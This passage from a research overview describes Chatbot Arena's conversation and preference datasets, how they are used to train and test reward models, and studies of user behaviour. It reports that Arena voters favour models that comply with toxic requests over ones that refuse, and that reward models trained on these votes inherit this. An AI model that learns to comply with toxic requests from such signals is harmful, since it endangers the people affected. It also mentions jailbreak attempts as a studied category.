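# Chatbot Arena conversation and human preference datasets from LMSYS

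## What the site recorded and which release to use

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask large language models questions and vote on which of two answers is better. The research group LMSYS opened it in the spring of 2023. It is best known for a leaderboard that ranks models by those votes, but since the summer of 2023 its makers have also published samples of the site's conversations, some with votes and some without. Researchers use the samples to train reward models (models meant to give higher scores to answers people prefer), to study what people ask chatbots, and to test ways of ranking models.

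### Chat modes and votes

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three interfaces on the site. Visitors could chat with a single model, with two anonymous models picked at random, or with two models they chose themselves, shown side by side. The site still offers these modes, now called Direct, Battle and Side by Side. According to Arena's *FAQ*, Direct mode has no voting, and votes in Side by Side do not count toward the leaderboard because the voter knows which model is which.

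A battle is one comparison in which a user sees two models' answers to the same prompt and may vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The site draws two models and hides their names. The user types any prompt, reads both answers, and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". A user who cannot decide yet can keep chatting with both models before voting. The site shows the names only after the vote. To protect anonymity, the team filters out conversations that contain keywords such as "GPT" or "Anthropic".

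A vote is a single judgement on a whole exchange, with no reason or grade. Chiang and colleagues chose this design because a crowd of strangers would never apply a grading scale consistently. When a user votes after five turns, the data don't show which turn decided the vote. Many votes also name no winner. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that in the largest recent release, 35.8% of votes went to the first model, 36.7% to the second and 27.5% to ties or "both bad". Only votes with a winner give a preference pair in the usual sense, which is two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. "Both bad" is still worth keeping apart from "tie", because it is the only option that lets users judge absolute quality.

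Since a redesign that officially launched on May 27, 2025, users can ask a follow-up question after voting, and the site draws two new models to answer it. Before then, a vote more or less ended the conversation. According to LMArena, as the project then called itself, both new models receive the winning answer from the previous round as if it were part of their own conversation. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side. One such continuous conversation, which may contain several votes, is called an evaluation session, and a vote's position within it is the evaluation order. About 70% of votes have order one, and the longest session in the data reached order 118.

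Later votes in a session differ slightly from first votes because they measure how well a model continues from text that another model wrote. LMArena found that every Gemini model scored lower on all votes than on first votes alone, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from the first vote to the second was much smaller when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. The leaderboard counts all votes, but LMArena's statistics on topics and languages use only first votes from the new interface, so that one very active user doesn't count as much as dozens of others.

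### LMSYS, LMArena, Arena

Chatbot Arena, LMArena and Arena are names for the same project at different times. LMSYS, the research collective that built it, also built the open chatbot Vicuna and several other systems. In September 2024, Chatbot Arena moved to its own website, whose address already contained the name LMArena (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). On April 17, 2025, LMArena announced that it was becoming a company. McKay gives its legal name as Arena Intelligence Inc. in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company has called itself Arena since January 28, 2026.

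The 2023 releases are on Hugging Face, a public repository for models and datasets, under the account "lmsys", and most of the later ones are there under "lmarena-ai". In a paper, "the LMSYS data" or "Arena data" could refer to any of half a dozen datasets, which differ greatly.

### The releases up to July 2025

Chatbot Arena Conversations, the first release, holds 33,000 battles from April to June 2023, with answers from 20 models. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, the site had collected around 53,000 votes by publication, so the dataset includes more than half of them. Each record gives the two model names, the full text of both conversations, the vote, an anonymized user ID, the detected language and a timestamp. It also has a moderation flag, set automatically when a message may be sexual, violent, hateful, harassing or about self-harm, and a toxicity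 label from a classifier that LMSYS trained. Zheng and colleagues report 13,383 users, 96 languages and an average of only 1.2 turns per conversation. A few records are duplicates. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) keeps one comparison per question ID, which leaves 32,980.

Alongside it, LMSYS published about 3,300 expert judgements, mostly by graduate students, on answers to the 80 fixed questions of its MT-Bench test. The judgements come from a controlled study, not from visitors to the site.

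LMSYS-Chat-1M is thirty times larger than Chatbot Arena Conversations but has no votes. It contains one million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023, in 154 languages, drawn from all three interfaces. Each record has five fields: a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, the detected language and the moderation flag. Chiang and colleagues call it unsuitable for direct use in ranking studies because it contains only conversations. People still confuse it with the battle data. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M in its abstract as pairs of anonymous answers with a human preference label, a description that fits Chatbot Arena Conversations instead. The original paper may have added to the confusion, because it reports an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 39,000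 conversations they had selected by user votes. The team had those votes but did not include them in the release.

Zheng and colleagues list 210,479 users in a table, but this is a count of unique IP addresses, which their abstract rounds to 210K. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so someone who uses the site at home and again on a phone will usually count twice, while a whole university department behind one shared address may count once. The site required no registration, so there is no list of accounts to correct the number against. None of the five fields is a user ID, so an outside researcher cannot redo the count or follow one person across conversations.

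The models are also unevenly represented. Vicuna-13B accounts for 490,712 of the conversations, about 49%, because it was the default on the website. GPT-4 has 7,304 conversations and Claude 2 has 2,241. Any average over the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore largely reflects one small open model from 2023. The imbalance affects opening prompts less, since people typed them before seeing an answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts and generating new answers with another model, but that works less well for follow-up prompts, which respond to what Vicuna wrote.

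In May 2024 LMSYS again released conversations with votes, through Kaggle, a platform for prize competitions in data analysis, and asked entrants to predict which answer a user had preferred. LMSYS (2024) announced over 55,000 conversations with votes and over 70 models. It removed personally identifiable information (details such as names, addresses or phone numbers that can identify a person) and held back another 25,000 samples as a hidden test. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) counts 57,477 votes and 64 models in the public part; the missing models may be in the hidden part. The same paper also uses a similarly named file, "chatbot-arena-llm-judges", which is unsuitable for anyone who wants human preferences because its 49,938 labels come from a language model acting as judge.

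By January 21, 2024 the site had gathered 243,329 conversations with votes, and Chiang and colleagues promised in their 2024 paper to release over 100,000 of the votes. The Kaggle set is smaller than that, even with its hidden test set included. In February 2025 LMArena released 100,000 leaderboard conversations and their preferences, the largest such set the team had published until then, with *Arena Explorer*, a post about a tool for sorting prompts by topic. Judging by its size, this set is very probably the promised release, about a year late, but its votes may not be the ones the 2024 paper analysed.

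The 2025 set, which LMArena calls the 140K set, covers April 17 to July 25, 2025. The name rounds up. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) counts 135,634 votes, 53 models and 126 language labels. One row is one vote, and its fields are richer than those of any earlier text release:

- the two models and the result, which is "model_a", "model_b", "tie" or "both_bad";
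- the session's ID and the vote's evaluation order;
- the two conversations of the current round and, separately, the entire session up to that point, including answers from models that have since dropped out;
- counts of tokens and of formatting marks, for analyses that correct for style;
- labels for mathematics, creative writing, hard prompts, instruction following and code.

The 2023 file spells the both-bad result "tie (bothbad)", so the labels need to be matched when merging it with the 2025 votes. The 2025 votes span the May 27 redesign, and those from the first weeks come from an interface without follow-up rounds.

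Several smaller datasets serve more specialized purposes. *VisionArena* has 230,000 conversations about images between 73,000 users and 45 models, in 138 languages. Only the VisionArena-Battle subset, about 30,000 conversations, has votes; the other 200,000 are chats with a single model. *Search Arena* (2025) has 12,000 votes and 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web. A dataset from WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, has 10,501 prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provides 16,038 preference pairs from 6,120 people for testing reward models. The pairs were drawn from a sample in which the selected models appeared equally often, and duplicates, personal details and conversations flagged by moderation were then removed.

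| Release | Period | Size | Models | Users | Languages | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | April–June 2023 | 33,000 battles | 20 | 13,383 | 96 | Yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations | 25 | 210,479 IP addresses | 154 | No |
| Kaggle set | Released May 2024 | 57,477 battles | 64 | – | – | Yes |
| Arena Explorer set | Released February 2025 | 100,000 conversations | – | – | – | Yes |
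| 2025 set ("140K") | April 17–July 25, 2025 | 135,634 battles | 53 | – | 126 | Yes |
| VisionArena | Released 2025 | 230,000 conversations | 45 | 73,000 | 138 | For about 30,000 |
| Search Arena | Released 2025 | 24,000 conversations | – | – | – | 12,000 |

### After July 2025

No larger set of conversations seems to have followed the 2025 set, which *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* still calls the latest public release in September 2026. Arena's list of research posts from November 2025 to November 2026 announces only one dataset, of a different kind, though a small sample of conversations may well accompany one of the other posts.

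Arena describes the leaderboard history dataset of April 2026 as every leaderboard it has published, across ten arenas from text to video editing. The dataset holds the models' ratings, called Arena scores, along with the category, publication date and model's license. Arena's description mentions no prompts, answers or individual votes. Arena computes the scores from battles using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one side wins. A researcher can therefore use the scores to estimate how often one model would beat another, but not to find out who asked what or to recompute the ranking excluding, say, the later votes of each session.

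Most of Arena's data remains unpublished. By June 2026 it had counted more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, while the public vote sets above total roughly 400,000 votes, about half of 1% of all votes. Arena now says in its *FAQ* that it shares prompts, votes and model pairings but not full conversation logs. This seems inconsistent with the 2025 set, which has a field for the full conversation. The FAQ may be referring to the complete archive, or the policy may have tightened since.

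### Matching a release to a task

Training a reward model requires votes, which rules out LMSYS-Chat-1M and most of VisionArena despite their size. For text, the 2025 set is a natural place to start. Without ties and "both bad" votes, it has about 98,000 preference pairs. Keeping only first votes would leave around 69,000, if ties are as common among them as in the rest of the set. Including later votes is defensible too, but then all votes from one session belong on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the model will be tested on conversations it was trained on. The 2023 battles are a weaker choice for training because they only compare answers from that spring, so they provide few examples for learning to distinguish between two good modern answers. They do have the advantage of a user ID, which lets researchers check whether a few frequent voters drive a result.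 LMArena lists no such ID among the key fields of the 2025 set.

For a study of usage, breadth matters more than votes, and LMSYS-Chat-1M is hard to replace because it is the only large text release that includes people who came to chat with one model and had no interest in comparing two. Its five fields do not record which interface a conversation came from, so it is hard to tell these people apart from the voters. It covers only five months in 2023. The 2025 set adds a later period, but only for people in battles. A comparison of how different models answer should use the same number of conversations for each model, which means at most 2,241 each if Claude 2 is included.

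Research on recent models has to start with the 2025 set, which includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1. Its 53 models form 1,378 possible pairs, with an average of fewer than 100 votes per pair. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* kept only 16 of the models so that every pair had enough votes. For newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which Arena assessed in October 2026, the leaderboard history has scores, but researchers who need the conversations have to ask Arena for access.

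## Training and testing a reward model on the votes

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single numerical score, then train the model on preference pairs until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The finished model can replace a human voter in picking the best of several drafts, or supply the scores used to train a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

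### Preparing the votes

Visitors to the site often type the same prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that the AI company Cohere, where most of them work, received from the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeats eliminated 20% of the prompts on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, or 9% counting near-identical ones. Arena removes most duplicates before it publishes votes, but prompts can still recur from one release to the next.

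A repeated prompt is still useful if different models answered it, so deleting every copy wastes votes. But if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, the reward model may do well on the test from memory. All copies of a prompt should therefore go on the same side of the split, and so should all votes from one evaluation session.

More than a quarter of the votes in the 2025 set have no winner. Dropping them is simplest, and does little harm if the model only has to choose between two answers. But the model then gets no examples of answers that people found equally good. One alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does when it computes its scores. Another is to train a model that predicts ties as a separate outcome.

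### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how far the model's prediction was from each vote. The usual choice applies the Bradley-Terry model to single answers:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the two answers, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model gives the first answer a 69% chance of winning. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the user voted for the first answer, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the user voted for the other. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

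If a tie counts as half a win for each response, its loss is the average of those two losses, 0.77. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when both scores are equal.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. This means the training doesn't teach the model whether either answer was good. "Both bad" votes do provide this information, so it makes more sense to drop them here and use them to train a separate model that predicts whether an answer is acceptable.

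Training a reward model on the votes takes little computing. For *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained reward models on seven preference datasets, one of which combined Arena's 100,000-vote set with the 2025 set. They started from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and made one pass through the data on four GPUs. A version with 8 billion parameters generally predicted the votes no better.

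### Testing on votes the model has not seen

The 2024 Kaggle competition opened this task to anyone. LMSYS offered $100,000 in prizes, including $25,000 for first place. Zhou shared a model on Hugging Face that illustrates the format. It takes the prompt and both answers and returns the probabilities that the user will choose the first model, choose the second, or call a tie.

The winning method relied on distillation, training a small model to reproduce a large one's predictions. According to *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* by Golubev, who came 33rd, the winner divided the data into five parts and trained a large model, such as Llama 3 70B or Qwen2 72B, five times, leaving out a different part each time. The winner then distilled each of the resulting models into a copy of the much smaller Gemma-2-9B and averaged the copies' trained layers to get a single model. Distillation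 helps because the large model's probabilities also indicate how close a decision was, while a vote records only the outcome.

Kaggle ranked the entries by log loss, the average negative log of the probability an entry gave to the actual outcome, where lower is better. CLIST, a site that collects contest results, lists 79th place at 0.99. Giving each of the three outcomes equal probability would score 1.10. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to putting about 37% on the actual outcome instead of 33%, which is a small gain given the large amount of computing involved. A second contest, on multilingual conversations, ran from November 2024 to February 2025 as part of the WSDM conference.

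Simple accuracy looks better, but the highest achievable score is also low. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, whose benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations, reports that the best dedicated reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes and a group of language models judging together agreed with 68.6%. These figures exclude ties, so guessing would get 50%. Some disagreement is unavoidable because two people can read the same pair of answers and vote differently.

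Guessing is also a weak baseline, because the prompt and the names of the two models already predict some of the votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a system that estimates which model will win from this information alone. Its developers tested it on 41,507 held-out comparisons among 34 models. Predicting votes from the overall leaderboard gave a lower loss than coin flips, and the best version of the system reduced the loss further by several times as much. A reward model that reads the answers should be able to beat such a system, and comparing the two is more informative than comparing the reward model with chance.

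### Which test scores predict a better chatbot

Most people who train a reward model want to use it to improve a chatbot. Testing that directly takes a full training run and fresh human votes, so developers look for easier tests that predict the result. To find out which ones do, Preference Proxy Evaluations ran the full test on nine reward models in September 2024.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from the Arena. Nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, the team built a set of preference pairs, using the model's top-scoring answer to each prompt as the "chosen" one and picking a "rejected" one at random by rank. The team then trained nine copies of Llama, one on each set, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It put the nine copies on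 Chatbot Arena with their names hidden, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

| Reward model used for tuning | Arena score | Change from untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 |
| *None (untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct)* | 1178 | – |
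| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 10 points in either direction, so only four of the nine reward models produced a chatbot clearly better than the untuned model. The best chatbot scored 38 points higher than the untuned model, enough to win about 55% of comparisons between them. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better chatbots. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and the larger InternLM2 did worse than the smaller one.

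Among the tests that need little compute, accuracy on individual human preference pairs predicted these results best. The correlation reached 0.80 when the team gave more weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories than to its average. Weak categories matter because a chatbot in training can exploit the reward model's mistakes on any kind of prompt.

The match between a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots and people's ranking had almost no predictive value. The paper suggests that accuracy works better because it checks each pair separately instead of averaging over many. The training method probably matters too. A reward model can rank chatbots well by recognizing the general style of the strong ones, but that skill helps much less in this experiment, where it had to choose between 16 answers from the same Llama model.

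With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. The team also compared many tests before finding the best one, and all nine runs used the same base model and training method.

Four of the benchmark's authors, Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu, also worked on Athene, which took the top two places. Voters couldn't see which model was which, so this overlap can't have swayed their votes. But people who work closely with Arena data are well placed to build a reward model that suits Arena voters, so Athene's lead may be smaller elsewhere.

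### What the votes reward

A reward model can predict votes well without showing the reasons for them. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Movva and colleagues presented a method for finding out what voters liked without deciding in advance what to look for.

The researchers first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists down into a few recognizable components, to represent these differences with 32 features, of which about four were active in any one pair. A language model described each feature from example pairs, using phrases such as "refuses user's request". Another checked each description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only the features whose descriptions were accurate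 on those pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

On the Arena votes, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, raised it by 19 points, and avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14. These figures come from English conversations and exclude questions with an objectively correct answer, such as math and coding problems. They are correlations, so an answer full of headings may win partly because it is better organized, and controlling for length doesn't rule this out.

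The penalty for refusals is a problem because it also falls on models that are right to refuse. In the pairs with the strongest refusal signal, Movva and colleagues found models correctly declining toxic requests while the other model often complied, and users overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, showed the opposite preference, so developers who combine the two datasets train on contradictory labels.

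A reward model trained on the Arena votes learned this preference. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, it chose the right answer only 8.9% of the time. Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal signal and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other sections. The "+37%" in their abstract is this gain in percentage points.

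This repair takes little work because 1,000 pairs are a small part of the data, but the model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. The reversed votes also reflect what the researchers think people should prefer rather than what users chose. That is reasonable for training a chatbot, but a study of what Arena users prefer should use the original votes.

### Reward models that overrate particular models

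Arena scores can help correct a reward model even without individual votes. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score answers from many chatbots to the same 805 prompts. Chatbots with higher Arena scores generally got higher rewards, but there were exceptions. For example, Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preference data, sometimes got higher rewards than much stronger ones.

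CHARM uses the Arena scores to work out how often the overrated model should win. Suppose it is 100 points below a reference model on the leaderboard, so the Arena formula predicts that it will win 36% of their comparisons. If the reward model's scores imply 60%, CHARM lowers all the overrated model's scores by the same amount, chosen so that they imply 36%. It then uses the adjusted scores to relabel the winner of each pair, and trains the reward model on the new labels.

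With Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO as the overrated model and GPT-4o-mini as the reference, this correction raised the accuracy of the popular reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench, a test built around subtle differences between answers. On the chat questions, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same pairs with unadjusted labels made almost no difference, so the gain came from the correction, not the extra data. The correction helped most where the reward model had been furthest from the Arena scores, and it made a reward model that was already close slightly worse.

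The adjustment also changed which styles won. In the original labels, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in winning answers as in losing ones, but after the adjustment they appeared only 0.61 times as often.

Zhu and colleagues assume that Arena scores are the right standard, so CHARM can pass on whatever the voters overvalue, including compliance with toxic requests. It also uses one fixed adjustment for all prompts, even though a chatbot may be overrated on factual questions but not on math. Separate adjustments for six kinds of prompt added another 0.9 points on RM-Bench. CHARM's main advantage for outside researchers is that it needs only the scores, so it also works with models too recent for the public vote sets.

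### Fine-tuning on the conversations

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on Arena conversations, without a reward model. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama2-7B on each of two selections from their logs. HighQuality contained 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For Upvote, they used user votes to choose 39,000 conversations with open models.

HighQuality-7B scored 47.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 6.03 on MT-Bench. Upvote-7B scored 45.0% and 5.86. Both improved on the original Llama2-7B, which scored 42.4% and 3.95. Zheng and colleagues attribute Upvote-7B's lower scores to the weaker answers of open models at the time. This is plausible because a vote picks the better of two answers, and in 2023 both could be poor. But the HighQuality dataset contained 33 million tokens (pieces of words) and Upvote only 19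 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer quality. They also warn that the logs may contain questions from both tests.

Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in 2025. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. They then compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% overall. The corresponding MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

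LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment can't support a claim about the leaderboard itself. This is a fair objection to the 112% figure. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena rankings, but that correlation was found for ordinary models and may not hold for one trained on prompts like those in the test. Still, the win rate more than doubled, which shows that Arena data help a great deal on Arena-like prompts. Singh and colleagues also argue that the gains don't carry over to other tasks, but their evidence for this is thinner. They offer one knowledge test, on which the copy trained on the most Arena data did better than the copy trained on less.

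### Unequal access to the data

If Arena data help that much, unequal access to them matters. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the site sends to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have only the public releases, or can request 20% of the data involving their models. Based on how many battles each company's models took part in, they estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7%.

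A developer that tests several unreleased versions at once collects more prompts. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. When Cohere went from testing one version to testing three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena replied that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It also said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. Neither point contradicts the finding that the data are unevenly distributed. LMArena did dispute the share of open models, putting it at 40.9% rather than the 8.8% it attributed to its critics. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and adding their figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

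## Studying how people use chatbots from the conversations

The conversations also show what people ask chatbots and how they react to disappointing answers. Chatbot companies rarely publish their logs, so much outside research on these questions relies on a few public datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M and the 2025 set.

### Sorting prompts by topic

For an overview of LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations and extracted the user prompts, including follow-up questions. They dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, converted the rest into embeddings, and used the k-means algorithm to group them into 20 clusters of similar prompts. To name each cluster, they asked GPT-4 to summarize the common topic of the 100 prompts nearest its center.

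Most of the questions were about coding and software, which made up five clusters. Three clusters contained unsafe topics, and most of the others covered uses such as general knowledge, business and writing. But two clusters held many near-identical prompts built from the same template. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted these in batches, and they warn that the chart may not reflect what people really ask about.

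The number of topics also depends on the method. With k-means, the researcher sets the number in advance. Chiang and colleagues used an algorithm that determines the number from the data, and got 600 clusters from the site's battles. The largest cluster contained about 1% of the prompts.

Removing repeated prompts can eliminate more than half the data. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) describes a strict cleaning that reduced the 777,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M to 295,000. The researchers removed conversations whose first message appeared more than three times, such as "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", which appeared almost 1,000 times. They also removed conversations whose first prompt began or ended with the same 25 characters as another. This second rule probably removes many genuine requests too. "Write a short story about" is exactly 25 characters long,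 so the rule would remove the requests of two people who wanted stories on different subjects. Running an analysis with and without the repeats is safer because it shows whether the result depends on them.

### Changes over time

LMArena's charts for the 2025 set show a sharp fall in instruction-following prompts, which set specific requirements for the answer. Most of this fall came from a change in the language model that labels the prompts. LMArena had replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3, which applied this label less often. In LMArena's tests, DeepSeek-V3 applied the label wrongly less often but missed more prompts that should have had it. The charts also show more coding and hard prompts and fewer math and creative writing prompts, and the new model may have affected some of these figures too. Measuring a trend reliably requires labeling old and new prompts with the same model.

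Counting every vote can also distort the results. About 70% of votes are the first in their evaluation session, and the rest mostly continue a topic already counted. If the user behind the longest session, which has 118 votes, was debugging a program, counting every vote would add 118 coding prompts instead of one. LMArena avoids this by using only first votes, although someone who starts ten sessions is still counted ten times.

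The decline of English is harder to explain away. English made up 77% of the site's battle conversations up to January 2024, according to Chiang and colleagues, but slightly more than half in mid-2025. The mid-2025 figure covers only first votes, but even if all subsequent votes, about 30% of the total, had been in English, the share would have been only around two thirds. A study limited to English leaves out about a fifth of LMSYS-Chat-1M, but nearly half of the mid-2025 data.

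### How users mistreat models

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied hostility and pressure directed at language models. They analysed all 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contain about 1.5 million user messages. To find mistreatment, they used the dataset's moderation flags and searched for text patterns in eight categories: profanity, insults, threats, jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its rules), sexual coercion, demanding speech, identity hate and deceptive manipulation.

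Pattern matching, the moderation system, or both flagged 4.96% of user messages, but the two methods mostly flagged different ones. Only 10.2% of the messages that matched a pattern also had a moderation flag for harassment or hate. The moderation system detects toxic text regardless of its target, so it can flag a request for a racist joke and miss a jailbreak that contains nothing toxic.

Both methods raised many false alarms. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 check samples of the flagged messages, excluding fiction, quotations and hostility toward other people. It judged 82.4% of the jailbreak matches genuine, but only 11.5% of the profanity matches. The team then corrected the count for these errors, leaving out messages with only a sexual, violent or self-harm flag. The calculation works out roughly as follows:

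| Flagged by | Messages | Judged genuine | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both methods | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Harassment or hate flag only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | – | 13,470 |

Together, the two methods detected mistreatment in 0.90% of all user messages, but this excludes any mistreatment they missed. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found mistreatment in four. All 29 came from one part of the dataset, so they can't support an estimate for the whole, but the true rate could be several times higher.

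Harassment also varied greatly between models. The moderation system flagged it in 0.54% of conversations with Claude 1 and 7.21% of those with FastChat-T5-3B, a small open model. The differences were largest in opening messages, which people wrote before seeing any answer, so they probably weren't mainly a reaction to weaker models' answers. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly attracted different users. That explanation can't apply to anonymous battles, where users didn't choose the models, and the dataset doesn't show which conversations were battles.

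The most surprising result is that hostile messages were more common after a model apologized. After an apology, 3.16% of the next user messages matched a hostile pattern, compared with 1.66% after other answers. The odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology, controlling for refusals, length and position in the conversation. The ratio was 1.69 when the team dropped three imprecise categories of patterns, including the one with phrases such as "stop apologizing", which are unlikely to occur without an apology. Controlling for hostility in the user's previous message lowered the ratio from 1.56 to 1.25, so much of the link comes from conversations that were already hostile.

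Across models, the relationship was reversed, and those that apologized more received less hostility. Zeng and colleagues suggest that users resent apologies that come without a useful answer, and that the models that apologize most tend to be better trained and less frustrating overall. But a difficult task could lead to both an apology and an angry user, so only an experiment that varied the apologies could show whether they cause hostility.

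The timing of mistreatment varied by type. Jailbreaks and other forms of pressure fell from 1.14% of first messages to 0.53% of second ones. Profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth ones. That rate also rose within conversations that lasted at least twelve turns, so the increase isn't simply due to angry users staying longer.

Zeng and colleagues caution that the rates may not apply to ordinary chatbot use, because people in these sessions are testing and comparing models. They recommend repeating the analysis on logs from deployed assistants.

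### Choosing prompts for a benchmark

Researchers can also use the prompts to test new models. Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called Arena-Hard-200 from battles in their logs. They wanted prompts that require several skills at once, such as a request to explain gravity to a ten-year-old with a simple example. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each prompt from 1 to 10 for how well it would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness.

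To check the ratings, the team compared user votes on 50 prompts rated above 8 and 50 rated below 2. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of the top-rated prompts but only 22% of the bottom-rated ones. With so few prompts, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the ratings clearly helped, but it is uncertain how much. The final benchmark contained the 200 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-4 all rated 9 or higher. GPT-4, which had helped choose the prompts, also graded the answers.

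Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe its successor, Arena-Hard-Auto, the 500-prompt test that Singh and colleagues used. The team started with 200,000 Arena prompts, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and domain knowledge, and gave it one point for each quality it had. The team discarded prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics averaging fewer than 5, then took two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

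The new benchmark separated models much better than MT-Bench. Among 20 leading models, the confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. But its prompts were selected to exclude easy and vague requests, so the benchmark is weak evidence of what people usually ask.

### Whom the conversations represent

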